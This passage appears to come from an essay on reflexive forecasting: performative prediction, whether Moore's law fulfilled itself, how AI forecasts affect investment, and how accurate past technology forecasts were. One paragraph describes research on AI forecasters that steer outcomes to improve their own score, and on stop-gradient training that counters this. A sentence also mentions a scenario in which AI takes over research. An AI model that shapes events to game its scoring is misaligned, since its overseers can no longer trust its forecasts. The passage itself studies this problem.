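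Sometimes people want to use a forecast to prevent what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors using a prediction that a patient will develop an illness to try to prevent that illness. If they succeed, the prediction will look like an error in a simple comparison with the outcome.

### Can a published forecast still come true?

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion didn't follow. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which affect nothing, from public ones, which may. Let *p* be a published forecast between 0 and 1, and let *R*(*p*) be the outcome that follows its publication. The forecast comes true if

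*p* = *R*(*p*)

They showed that at least one such forecast exists if *R* is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, and the outcome, like the forecast, stays between 0 and 1. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. Because *R* has no jumps, the gap between outcome and forecast must therefore be zero somewhere as the forecast rises from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose 60% of factories would buy a new machine next year if nobody published a forecast. A forecast of high demand puts some of them off, because they expect high prices and long delays. If someone publishes *p*, the share that buys is

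0.6 − 0.5*p*

Announcing 0.6 produces 0.3, so a forecast that would have been right in private is badly wrong in public. Announcing 0.4 produces 0.4.

The result depends on the outcome varying continuously with the forecast. Suppose 70% of factories will buy the machine if the published forecast is below 50%, but a forecast of 50% or more will lead the government to restrict the machine, cutting the share to 20%. Then no published forecast can be correct.

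*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) avoids the continuity requirement by building on methods related to calibration, which judge many forecasts together. A simple version works in the example if the forecaster covers many similar markets and announces 49.9% in 60% of them and 50% in the rest. The average outcome is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%, or 50%, which almost equals the average forecast, though every individual forecast is wrong. This would hardly help someone forecasting a single event, such as the date of an invention.

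When the outcome is uncertain, a correct forecast may not exist even if people respond smoothly to forecasts. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that in markets with such uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

In other cases, several forecasts could come true. If a bank's depositors all believe what they read, a forecast that everyone will withdraw their money may prove correct if published, and so may a forecast that nobody will. The forecaster then can't choose between them on accuracy, although the bank's survival depends on the choice.

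### Why the forecaster may not know the response

Even if a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing how people will react. As Palacio-Vera points out, this includes knowing how much they will believe the forecast. If publication has only half the expected effect in the factory example, the outcome is 0.6 − 0.25*p*. Announcing 0.4 then produces 0.5, and the correct forecast is 0.48.

A forecaster might try to learn the response by publishing last year's outcome as this year's forecast. Starting from 0.6, she would get 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.375, and approach 0.4. If the response is instead 1 − 1.5*p*, the correct forecast is still 0.4, but the same procedure moves away from it. Starting from 0.5, she would get 0.25, then 0.625, then about 0.06. Buyers react so strongly that each error is one and a half times as large as the one before.

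According to *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), a forecaster who knows the reaction exactly can correct for it in full and publish an unbiased forecast. If the reaction is uncertain, the best forecast is generally biased. In the factory example, suppose the strength of the reaction averages 0.5 but varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. Publishing 0.36 gives the smallest expected squared error, although the average outcome will be 0.42. A higher forecast would be closer to the average outcome but would make the outcome more variable. A steady bias in published forecasts therefore doesn't prove that the forecasters are making a mistake.

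The economist Robert Lucas raised a related problem in 1976. Economists were using relationships in past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that those relationships depended on how people behaved under the old policies, so they could change when the policies did. For example, inflation and unemployment had often moved in opposite directions. If a government raised inflation in the hope of reducing unemployment, workers and firms would come to expect higher inflation, and the old relationship could disappear.

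The Lucas critique applies even if nobody publishes the forecast. Suppose solar prices have fallen by 10% a year while governments subsidized production. A minister who privately expects prices to keep falling at that rate might withdraw the subsidies, and prices might then fall more slowly because the trend depended partly on that support.

### Performative prediction

Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought reflexivity into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction. Developers usually train a model as if its use would not affect the data. But if a bank charges people higher interest because a model predicts they will default on a loan, the higher payments may make them more likely to default. The next version of the model will then be trained on data that the first one affected.

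Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining it on those data would not change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain when repeated retraining is certain to reach such a model. Let *ε* be the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Let *β* measure how strongly a shift in the data affects the training, and let *γ* measure how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best fit. Under some technical assumptions, retraining converges if

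*ε* < *γ* ÷ *β*

With squared errors and a single forecast, *γ* and *β* are equal, so repeated forecasts converge only if a change in the forecast moves the outcome by a smaller amount. This is why they converged when the response was 0.5 and diverged when it was 1.5.

A stable forecast doesn't always get the best score. Suppose 0.6 − 0.5*p* is now the probability that a product will launch on time, and the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between *p* and the result, counted as 1 or 0. If the forecaster announces 0.4, the true probability is also 0.4, and the average penalty is 0.24. Announcing 0.425 lowers the true probability to 0.3875, so the forecast is wrong. But the average penalty falls slightly, to 0.239, because the outcome is now further from an even chance and easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

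The same problem could affect AI forecasters. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study an AI trained to maximize its forecasting score when its forecasts can influence events. To address the problem, they leave the forecast's influence out of the calculation that adjusts the AI during training. In the launch example, this would lead to a forecast of 0.4, whereas including that influence would lead to 0.425.

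### Did Moore's law make itself true?

The Black–Scholes–Merton formula is a well-known example in the sociology of finance of a model that changed what it modelled. Traders used it to decide which stock options were cheap or expensive, and their trades moved prices towards the formula's values. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes three levels of influence that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguished in such cases. People may simply use a model, its use may change their behaviour, or the changed behaviour may make the world more like the model. Moore's law would be self-fulfilling only if it had the third level of influence.

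Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to about two years. Moore said his prediction, now known as Moore's law, became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

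The semiconductor industry's roadmaps show how a forecast could help bring about what it predicts. A new generation of chips requires new optical equipment, chemicals, materials and testing machines, most of which chipmakers buy from other companies. If one supplier is two years late, the others may earn nothing from their investment in the meantime. A shared timetable reduces this risk. Suppose five suppliers must all be ready in the same year, and each independently has a 50% chance of being ready if it has to guess the date, but a 90% chance if it knows it. The chance that all five are ready rises from 3% to 59% when they know the date.

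Chip companies began planning in this way in the 1980s. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004) traces the industry's roadmaps to workshops in 1987 that shaped the plans of SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers. In 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association developed a national roadmap, which extended existing trends to 2010. The roadmap became international in 1999, and Semiconductor Digest describes it as an industry-standard version of Moore's law.

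Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore and his colleagues promoted Moore's law deliberately. Intel could keep up with the law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment, so its leaders publicized it and helped establish the roadmaps. This is good evidence that the forecast changed behaviour. It also means many of the people involved understood what they were doing, so by Biggs's definition the roadmap was partly a convention.

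However, Moore's law may have had little influence in its early years. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) quotes Moore's recollection of his 1975 forecast: "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". If Moore remembered correctly, belief in the law can't explain why chips had improved so fast over the previous decade. The early trend was also less regular than it looked. Moore's 1975 graph included no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he plotted only those close to the limit of what manufacturers could make.

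Moore's new forecast in 1975 also got the timing wrong. He expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980, partly because a new type of memory chip would leave little room for cleverer designs. The new memory failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and growth slowed almost at once. Moore was right about the new rate, but because the slowdown came early, chips contained fewer components than he had forecast.

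Mollick argues that later writers made Moore's law look more accurate by changing what it meant. They applied it at different times to the number of components, the density of memory chips and the speed of processors. For memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, he found a doubling time of about 26 months. If writers set the law's exact rate only after the industry had achieved it, the law can't have caused that rate.

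Competition is another possible explanation for the steady pace. By the late 1970s manufacturers were using more standardized methods and products, which made it easier for foreign companies to enter the market. Memory chips from different companies were close substitutes, and buyers wanted each new generation. A company that fell behind would lose sales whether or not it had heard of Moore's law. Mollick thinks foreign competition was critical to keeping up the pace, though companies may also have used the published trend to judge how fast their rivals would move.

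The roadmap's errors help separate these explanations. The 1994 edition expected features of 70 nanometres in 2010, but Intel was selling chips made with a 65-nanometre process by early 2006. Process names correspond only loosely to the size of any feature, but the industry was clearly ahead of schedule. The roadmap may have encouraged companies to try to beat it, which would have influenced the industry without making the forecast come true.

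The 2001 edition, by contrast, forecast clock speeds above 10 gigahertz by 2010. The same companies used the same planning process, but heat stalled speeds at less than half that level. Coordination could help manufacturers reach a rate of progress that the technology allowed, but not get past the limit set by heat.

According to HPCwire, the final international roadmap predicted that the ordinary shrinking of transistors would reach an economic limit in 2021, but that Moore's law would continue in other ways. By then the roadmaps had probably made progress more regular and perhaps faster. But they don't explain why doubling took about two years instead of one or four, or why products without a comparable roadmap, such as beer, also followed an exponential cost trend.

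### A difference between targets

Merton thought self-fulfilling prophecies were peculiar to human affairs, and pointed out that predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. This is true of the comet, but people can now alter the orbits of some small bodies. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. A forecast that an asteroid would hit the Earth could lead people to prevent the collision.

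Climate forecasts can also change what happens. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit these gases, and production eventually fell by more than 98%. They were responding to observed damage as well as to the forecast, because scientists had reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

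The course of an epidemic depends on both biology and human behaviour. In March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 could kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to control it. A week later the government told people to stay at home. Far fewer people died in that first wave, but this doesn't refute the estimate, which assumed no response. It is hard to say how much the estimate influenced the response, since ministers could also see what was happening in Italian hospitals and many people had already begun to stay at home.

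Whether a forecast is reflexive therefore depends on what is being forecast and who can act on it.

| Target | How publication could change it |
|---|---|
| Rain in a town tomorrow | Almost no way |
| Deaths in tomorrow's flood | People leave the area |
| Global temperature in 2100 | Governments and companies cut emissions |
| Price of solar modules in five years | Buyers and manufacturers change their plans |
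| Date of a new generation of chips | Suppliers coordinate their investment |

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome too little to notice. Suppose a forecast of cheap solar modules persuades people to order more, so that cumulative production in five years is 10% higher than it would have been. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 20%, the extra production lowers it by only about 3%. Solar prices ordinarily vary by around 15% from their trend in a single year, so nobody would see the effect in the price record. The calculation also assumes that production causes prices to fall, which Lafond and colleagues did not consider established.

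Most of the cost series that researchers have used for hindcasts show no visible response to forecasts. Some of them track products such as sorbitol, whose future price few people outside the industry had reason to discuss. But the people who made and bought these products had their own expectations, and we can't tell from price records alone whether those expectations affected prices.

If people respond to a forecast in a consistent way, their response needn't change how forecast errors grow. If publishing a forecast always lowers a price by 3%, for example, forecasters can estimate the effect and allow for it. Bank runs and political thresholds are harder to forecast because a small change in the forecast can produce a large change in the outcome. Such targets may differ in kind from rainfall, but that doesn't make technology as a whole different in kind from physical systems.

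### Forecasts that influence AI development

AI forecasts can affect the spending and rules that determine how fast AI develops. Publishing a scaling law doesn't change the law, but it may persuade a company to buy computing power sooner. Forecasts based on the company's earlier plans will then predict AI progress later than it happens.

A forecast can support an investment of this sort by making a large training run less risky. In its 2023 report on the language model GPT-4, for example, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. This doesn't prove that OpenAI would have spent less without those predictions.

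A forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has a more direct link to money. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he argued that AI as capable as human researchers was plausible by 2027. He then started an investment fund with the same name and outlook, which had more than $1.5 billion by 2025. The forecast evidently helped to direct investment. But a fund that buys existing shares doesn't necessarily pay for new data centres, and his investors may already have shared his views, so it is unclear whether the forecast brought such AI any closer.

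Forecasts have also supported calls to slow AI down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organization that works on risks from technology, asked developers in an open letter to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, because of what future systems might do. No leading developer announced such a pause, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched a new AI company within four months. In October 2025 the institute organized another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence and cited companies' aim of building it in the coming decade.

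Regulators also impose restrictions in response to incidents and alleged violations. Nine days after the 2023 letter, Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT. It cited a recent leak of users' data and said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal information. Later that year, California suspended Cruise's driverless taxis after one dragged a pedestrian along the road. If such a restriction delays AI, the delay is an outside shock rather than an effect of the forecast, though an incident can also make people take an earlier warning more seriously.

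Publishing a forecast that powerful AI will arrive within a few years could make its early arrival more or less likely. The forecast can lead one government to slow its companies down and another to help them move faster, and it can attract investors. The forecaster may not know which reaction will be larger. In 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, said in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. Asked whether the United States might pause development, he worried that China would continue.

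## What the record of past technology forecasts shows

Hindcasts of technology costs test a formula, but most published technology forecasts are statements by people, often about whether something will exist by a certain year. Several researchers have counted how many old forecasts of this kind came true.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical experts did little better than other people, and predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

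### Grading by panel and grading by date

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel graded the list. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in each of the other eight fields.

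Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organization, describes the method in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). Eight judges scored each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant that it hadn't happened yet, and a 5 meant that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts passed, which required an average score of 2 or lower. Satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers were among the best rated, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

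This rule combines whether the event happened with how impressive the forecast was. If four judges gave a forecast a 1 and four gave it a 3, it passed, although half the panel thought the event hadn't happened. If six judges gave it a 2 and two gave it a 3, it failed, although most of the panel thought the event had happened.

Researchers at the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, instead graded forecasts by date, counting one as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) examined about 300 technology forecasts and found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short horizons more accurate than long ones. According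 to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the group later checked 1,055 forecasts and again found that those based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion.

Carie Mullins, one of the group's researchers, then applied the same rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which Open Philanthropy commissioned, Mullins's team checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Overall, 35% succeeded, with rates of 37% for technology, 41% for demographics and 18% for the economy. The difference between technology and demographics could easily be due to chance, so on this evidence technology is not unusually hard or easy to forecast over long periods.

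In Mullins's analysis, forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 49% of the time, clearly beating random guessing, which would succeed 21% of the time. Mullins concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing, but the test doesn't support this for all of them. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for evidence that it was worse, so a lack of evidence counted in the method's favour. After outliers were removed, expert forecasts succeeded only 17% of the time.

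The success rate was also nearly the same at every horizon: 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 37% for longer ones. But a ten-year forecast had to be within three years to count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast only had to be within nine. On Mullins's assumptions, a random guess would succeed about 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. The ten-year forecasts beat guessing by a wide margin, but the longest ones may have beaten it only narrowly.

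Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favourable result. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. About two years before the 2020 deadline, ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 to 1. A technology counted as available if, by 2020, anyone in a developed country had demonstrated a finished system, offered it for sale or put it to use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

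Kott and Perconti contrast their 0.76 with the 14% success rate that Fye et al. found beyond ten years, but different grading rules explain part of the gap. If someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success because the weapon existed by 2020. Under the Tauri Group's rule, the forecast would fail because 2005 lies outside the window from 2013 to 2027.

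The measured success rate also depends on which documents are studied, so no single percentage can represent the accuracy of technology forecasts in general. Mullins used the same rule as Fye et al. and found a success rate of 37% for long-term technology forecasts, more than twice theirs. Open Philanthropy had chosen Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour.

### Whether and when

Fye et al. found that a larger share of the events predicted by experts had happened, while quantitative methods predicted dates more accurately. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur and quantitative methods at predicting when. This is plausible, since an engineer may know that a device is feasible without knowing when anyone will pay for it. But experts could also get a larger share right by choosing safer events to predict.

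Mullins's figures show a different pattern. By the time of the study, the events in only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had happened, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts from quantitative trends. The experts' dates were also less accurate, with an average error of ten years, against about five for the trend forecasts. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. They are therefore weak evidence about experts in general, and the division of labour that Fye et al. proposed remains uncertain.

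Both studies also found that predicted events came early about as often as they came late. But this comparison leaves out events that haven't happened, which makes the forecasters look less optimistic than they were, as in the test of AI models' forecasts of discoveries. In Mullins's data, 187 of the 423 forecasts left after removing outliers had no recorded date of fulfilment. If many of those events come decades late or never, the forecasters were too optimistic.

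### Why computing forecasts did better

The later studies give some support to Albright's result for computing. Fye et al. also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not explain the difference from their data. In their analysis, the field of technology had no statistically significant influence on accuracy. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for 38 statements about information, such as sensors and cyberattacks, and 0.65 for 43 statements about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles.

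Kott and Perconti calculated that so large a gap would rarely arise by chance. Their calculation treats the statements as independent, although several describe much the same thing, such as small drones that send pictures to troops. Sources also contradicted each other on whether aircraft would carry electromagnetic guns, and on a similar question about lasers, so at least two of the 43 physical statements had to be wrong. Leaving out those two failures would raise the physical average only to about 0.68, so they account for little of the gap.

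There are at least three possible explanations for the computing advantage, and they have different implications.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Steady trends | Forecasts that rest on measured trends do well in every field, and computing forecasts without such a trend do badly |
| Easier questions | The advantage disappears among forecasts that informed people thought equally likely at the time |
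| Lenient grading | The advantage shrinks when graders use exact criteria fixed in advance |

Albright suggests that steady trends made computing and communications easier to forecast. Equipment in both fields was already becoming cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so a forecaster could extend those trends. The success of quantitative trend forecasts in Mullins's study fits this view. In one NASA document forecasting space technology, 19 of 28 such forecasts succeeded.

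When a trend is fast, misjudging the threshold an application needs also causes a smaller error in its predicted date. Suppose an application will become practical once computing is cheap enough, and a forecaster misjudges the necessary price by a factor of four. Her date will be wrong by four years if the price halves every two years, but by about 45 years if it falls by only 3% a year. Over the 33 years that Kahn and Wiener considered, a price that halves every two years falls by a factor of about 90,000. An application that needed a thousandfold fall and one that needed a ten-thousandfold fall would both have arrived by 2000, so a forecaster could correctly predict an application's arrival by then without knowing which fall it needed.

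A long trend doesn't guarantee good forecasts. War on the Rocks' *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* describes a search for a regularity like Moore's law in weapons from medieval bows to modern tanks. It reports that even very different technologies with a similar function can form a steady trajectory. Yet statements about weapons that fire at visible targets had the lowest average score in Kott and Perconti's study, 0.50. A trend in overall performance may be little help in predicting whether a particular design, such as an electromagnetic gun, will work.

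In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, published STAR21, a set of forecasts for the US Army. They looked about 15 years ahead, with some research trends extending to 30. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21 Report*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) asked senior Army scientists to grade 104 topics. The section on computing, AI and robotics got a C, while biotechnology and advanced materials each got a B.

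STAR21's forecasts of processor speed were accurate, as the trend explanation implies. Its forecasts of neural networks and expert systems, which encode specialists' knowledge as rules, were too optimistic for the period. The report also failed to predict the World Wide Web. Its graders counted such omissions against it, whereas Albright, Mullins, and Kott and Perconti graded only what forecasters had predicted. Forecasters may therefore have predicted improvements in computers well but their uses badly. This evidence comes from letter grades for one report, and only two people graded its computing section, so it doesn't outweigh the other results.

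The questions about computing also look easier. Large companies were already using computers in 1967, so predicting that business use would become pervasive was safer than predicting that people would hibernate for months. One of the statements in Kott and Perconti's study was that multispectral sensors, which record several bands of light, would be available, but American satellites had carried them since 1972. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked experts in 1967 how likely they thought the 100 innovations were, so there is no baseline for how difficult each forecast was.

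The effect of lenient grading is harder to judge. Kahn and Wiener predicted "inexpensive high-capacity" communication, without giving a price or a capacity. A judge who used the Internet every day might easily give this a 1, offsetting other judges' doubts. In Kott and Perconti's data, counting scores of exactly 0.5 as failures reduces the share of correct information statements from 95% to 84%, and of physical statements from 70% to 63%. The gap narrows only from 25 percentage points to 21, so generosity in borderline cases explains little of it. But this doesn't show whether the graders gave full marks too easily.

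The existing records don't show which of the three explanations is right. A better test would identify which of the old forecasts rested on measured trends, estimate how likely each seemed when it was made, and grade them all by exact criteria. Even then, 100 innovations in nine fields average only 11 per field, so regrading one forecast would change a typical field's score by about nine percentage points. If steady trends explain computing's advantage, any field with such trends should share it, so it wouldn't make computing different in kind.

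### Defects in the records

When a forecast is worded vaguely, graders have to decide what it meant. Mullins's team wrote a dictionary to help them interpret such wording, in which "several" means four to ten and "significant" growth means more than 15%. Even so, 41% of the forecasts needed moderate or extensive interpretation. The 1964 RAND report predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. Soldiers had been using the bazooka since 1942, so Mullins's team assumed it had probably misunderstood the forecast.

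Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, or graders remove them. When a forecast stated that a technology might be possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti reworded it to state that the technology would be available. Mullins's team treated "likely" and "will" as the same and left out forecasts that used "may". Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance, another says that all ten will happen, and seven do. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, but both score seven out of ten if graders count a 70% chance as a prediction that the event will happen.

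Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims that their first 100 innovations were very likely. For another 25, which they considered less likely, they suggested even odds "give or take a factor of five", or chances between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the first 100 a chance above 83%. If so, they were severely overconfident, since only about 45% came true. But they also disclaimed any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future, so they may not have meant the figures so literally.

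Researchers can grade only a selected sample of past forecasts. Famous books are more likely to survive than obscure reports, and people may remember an old forecast because it proved strikingly right or wrong. Graders then discard forecasts that are too vague or too hard to check. Mullins's team found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess but could verify only 435 of them. Depending on how the other 326 turned out, the true success rate for all 761 could be from 20% to 63%.

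The selection also leaves out most negative forecasts. Mullins's data set contained no prediction that something would fail to happen before a certain date, so it didn't count the times people correctly doubted a technology. Kott and Perconti describe a rare exception, a study of 18 statements made in 1981 about mental health care over the next 30 years. Forecasters expected nine to come true and nine not to, and they were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

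Finally, graders know what happened, so someone who has seen the Web may read it into an old sentence about communication that its author meant quite differently. The date of grading can also affect the grade. In 2008 the Army's scientists reported that neural networks had not taken hold in the Army. That was a fair verdict on a 15-year forecast from 1992, but a grader today might be more impressed that the forecasters picked neural networks.

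### Daily scores and a single score

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, so they collect results quickly. Suppose a meteorologist gives an 80% chance of rain on 50 days a year. After two years she has 100 results, enough to estimate how often it rains on such days with a typical error of about 4 percentage points. If it rained on only 65 of those days, she can lower her next forecast.

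Someone who makes a 20-year technology forecast waits two decades for one result. Kahn died in 1983, 17 years before the deadline for his list, so he could learn from the innovations that had arrived early but not from the list's final results.

Making many forecasts at once only partly solves this problem. Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts shared a deadline, and the same events, such as the oil crises of the 1970s and the end of the Cold War, affected many of them. If the results of any two forecasts had a correlation of 0.1, we would learn about as much about the forecasters' accuracy from all 100 as from nine independent forecasts. Weather on neighbouring days is also correlated, but the correlation fades within days or weeks, and weather forecasters keep getting new cases.

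Technology forecasters get slow feedback because their horizons are long and the events are rare, which is also true of some forecasts of physical systems. Seismologists who forecast the Parkfield earthquake in 1985 waited 19 years for one result. Technology forecasters can learn faster by asking questions with short deadlines, as many people who forecast AI now do. Kott and Perconti also recommend a permanent system for making and grading forecasts. But a good record on one-year questions is only indirect evidence of accuracy at 20 years, because a trend has many more chances to break over the longer period.

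## How the claim could be tested across fields

The old technology forecasts can't show whether forecasting technology differs in kind from forecasting physical systems, because the people who graded them did not grade physical forecasts by the same rules. A fair comparison needs one procedure for both. The table gives four candidate procedures and the results that would support each side.

| Test | Supports a difference in degree | Supports a difference in kind | Origin of the design |
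|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at matched horizons | Skill follows one curve once each system has its own unit of time | The curves have different shapes in any units | Adapted from ecology |
| Shape of error growth | One growth curve fits both fields after rescaling | Errors level off in one field and not in the other | Proposed |
| Permutation entropy | Equal entropy goes with similar forecast errors in both fields | Equal entropy goes with very different errors | Adapted from physics |
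| Transfer of error bars | Rescaled error bars from one field contain the right share of outcomes in the other | The share drifts further from the right value at longer horizons | Proposed |

The designs marked "proposed" are suggestions, not established methods. So is the use of the other two to compare technologies with physical systems.

### Skill at matched horizons

Ten days is a long horizon for the weather and a negligible one for the price of a solar module, so each system needs its own unit of time. For weather, the unit could be the time in which errors double. For a cost that follows a random walk with drift, it could be the time the expected fall takes to catch up with the typical effect of random shocks. Over *τ* years, the expected fall in log cost is |*μ*| × *τ* and the typical shock is *K* × √*τ*. The two are equal after

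*T* = (*K* ÷ *μ*)²

years. With Farmer and Lafond's figures, *T* is about 2.3 years for solar modules and less than three months for transistors.

In *The ecological forecast limit revisited*, Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) set out how to find the horizon at which a forecast stops being useful. The forecaster needs observations, a way to score errors and a limit on how much error to tolerate. If that limit is the error of a baseline forecast, the forecast stops being useful when its skill relative to the baseline reaches zero. They tried such methods on a simulated animal population, a forest model and a machine-learning model of the land surface.

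They also distinguish this practical limit from a potential limit, which modellers find by testing a model against its own simulations, as if the model represented the system perfectly. They treat the practical limit as a lower bound on predictability and the potential limit as an upper bound. Comparing a potential limit for weather with a practical limit for costs would make technology look less predictable than it is.

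The choice of baseline can also decide the result. Suppose a forecaster knows the drift of a cost exactly, and her baseline is no change. Measured with squared errors, her skill at horizon *τ* is

*τ* ÷ (*τ* + *T*)

This skill against persistence is 0.5 at a horizon of one unit and 0.8 at four units, and it keeps rising. The skill of a weather forecast against climatology falls towards zero within a few weeks. Because the baselines differ, this contrast doesn't establish a difference in kind. Against persistence, the average of many weather runs would still have a skill of about 0.5 at long range, because persistence forecasts are so inaccurate there.

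A price that keeps falling has no stable average to use as a baseline, as weather forecasters use climatology. It is better compared with global temperature in a steadily warming climate. A projection of that warming also becomes more accurate relative to a no-change forecast as the decades pass, because the trend outgrows the year-to-year variation. On this test, cost trends would probably resemble climate trends more than daily weather.

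### The shape of error growth

Weather forecast errors grow roughly exponentially up to a ceiling, while errors in forecasts of log cost follow a power law with no ceiling. A simple way to compare these growth patterns is to divide the typical error at twice a given horizon by the typical error at that horizon. Rescaling the errors doesn't change this ratio, and rescaling time only changes the horizon at which each value of the ratio occurs.

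The table does this for two cases. In the weather example, errors start at one eighth of their maximum and double every two days. The cost column uses Farmer and Lafond's formula for independent shocks with 16 past changes.

| Horizon (days for weather, years for cost) | Ratio for weather | Ratio for cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

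The cost ratio rises slowly from 1.4 towards 2. The weather ratio climbs above 2 and then drops to 1, so changing the units cannot turn one column into the other. Researchers have measured the two error laws separately, and the results support a difference in kind between daily weather and the cost of an improving technology.

The way forecast errors grow doesn't support a difference in kind between physical systems and technologies in general. A grain of pollen in still water drifts at random as molecules hit it, and its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time, as does the typical effect of random shocks on the logarithm of a technology's cost. Errors in adoption forecasts must eventually level off, because a forecast of the share of households that own a device can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points.

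The result also depends on the scale used to measure errors. Suppose a forecaster in 2013 knew the drift and volatility of solar prices exactly, and the shocks were independent. Her error in the logarithm of the price would keep growing, but the standard deviation in dollars would peak at about $0.18 per watt after roughly six years and shrink to about $0.10 after 20, because the price would be so much lower. Anyone running this test should therefore choose the scale before looking at the errors. Logarithms suit costs because investors usually care about percentage changes.

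### Permutation entropy

The first two tests depend on the forecasting method, so a poor method can make a predictable system look random. Permutation entropy, which Christoph Bandt and Bernd Pompe introduced in 2002, measures how much regularity a series contains without using a forecast.

The analyst slides a window of *d* consecutive values along the series and notes only their order, for example "lowest, middle, highest". There are *d*! possible orders, or six when *d* is 3. If *p*(*π*) is the share of windows with order *π*, the permutation entropy is

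*H* = −Σ *p*(*π*) × log₂ *p*(*π*)

where the sum covers the orders that occur. Dividing by log₂(*d*!), the largest possible value, puts the entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, and predictability is

1 − *H* ÷ log₂(*d*!)

Take the series 2, 4, 7, 9, 5, 6, which contains four overlapping triples:

- 2, 4, 7: lowest, middle, highest
- 4, 7, 9: lowest, middle, highest
- 7, 9, 5: middle, highest, lowest
- 9, 5, 6: highest, lowest, middle

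One order has a share of 1/2 and two others have 1/4 each. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. The maximum is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58, so the predictability is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 2.58 ≈ 0.42.

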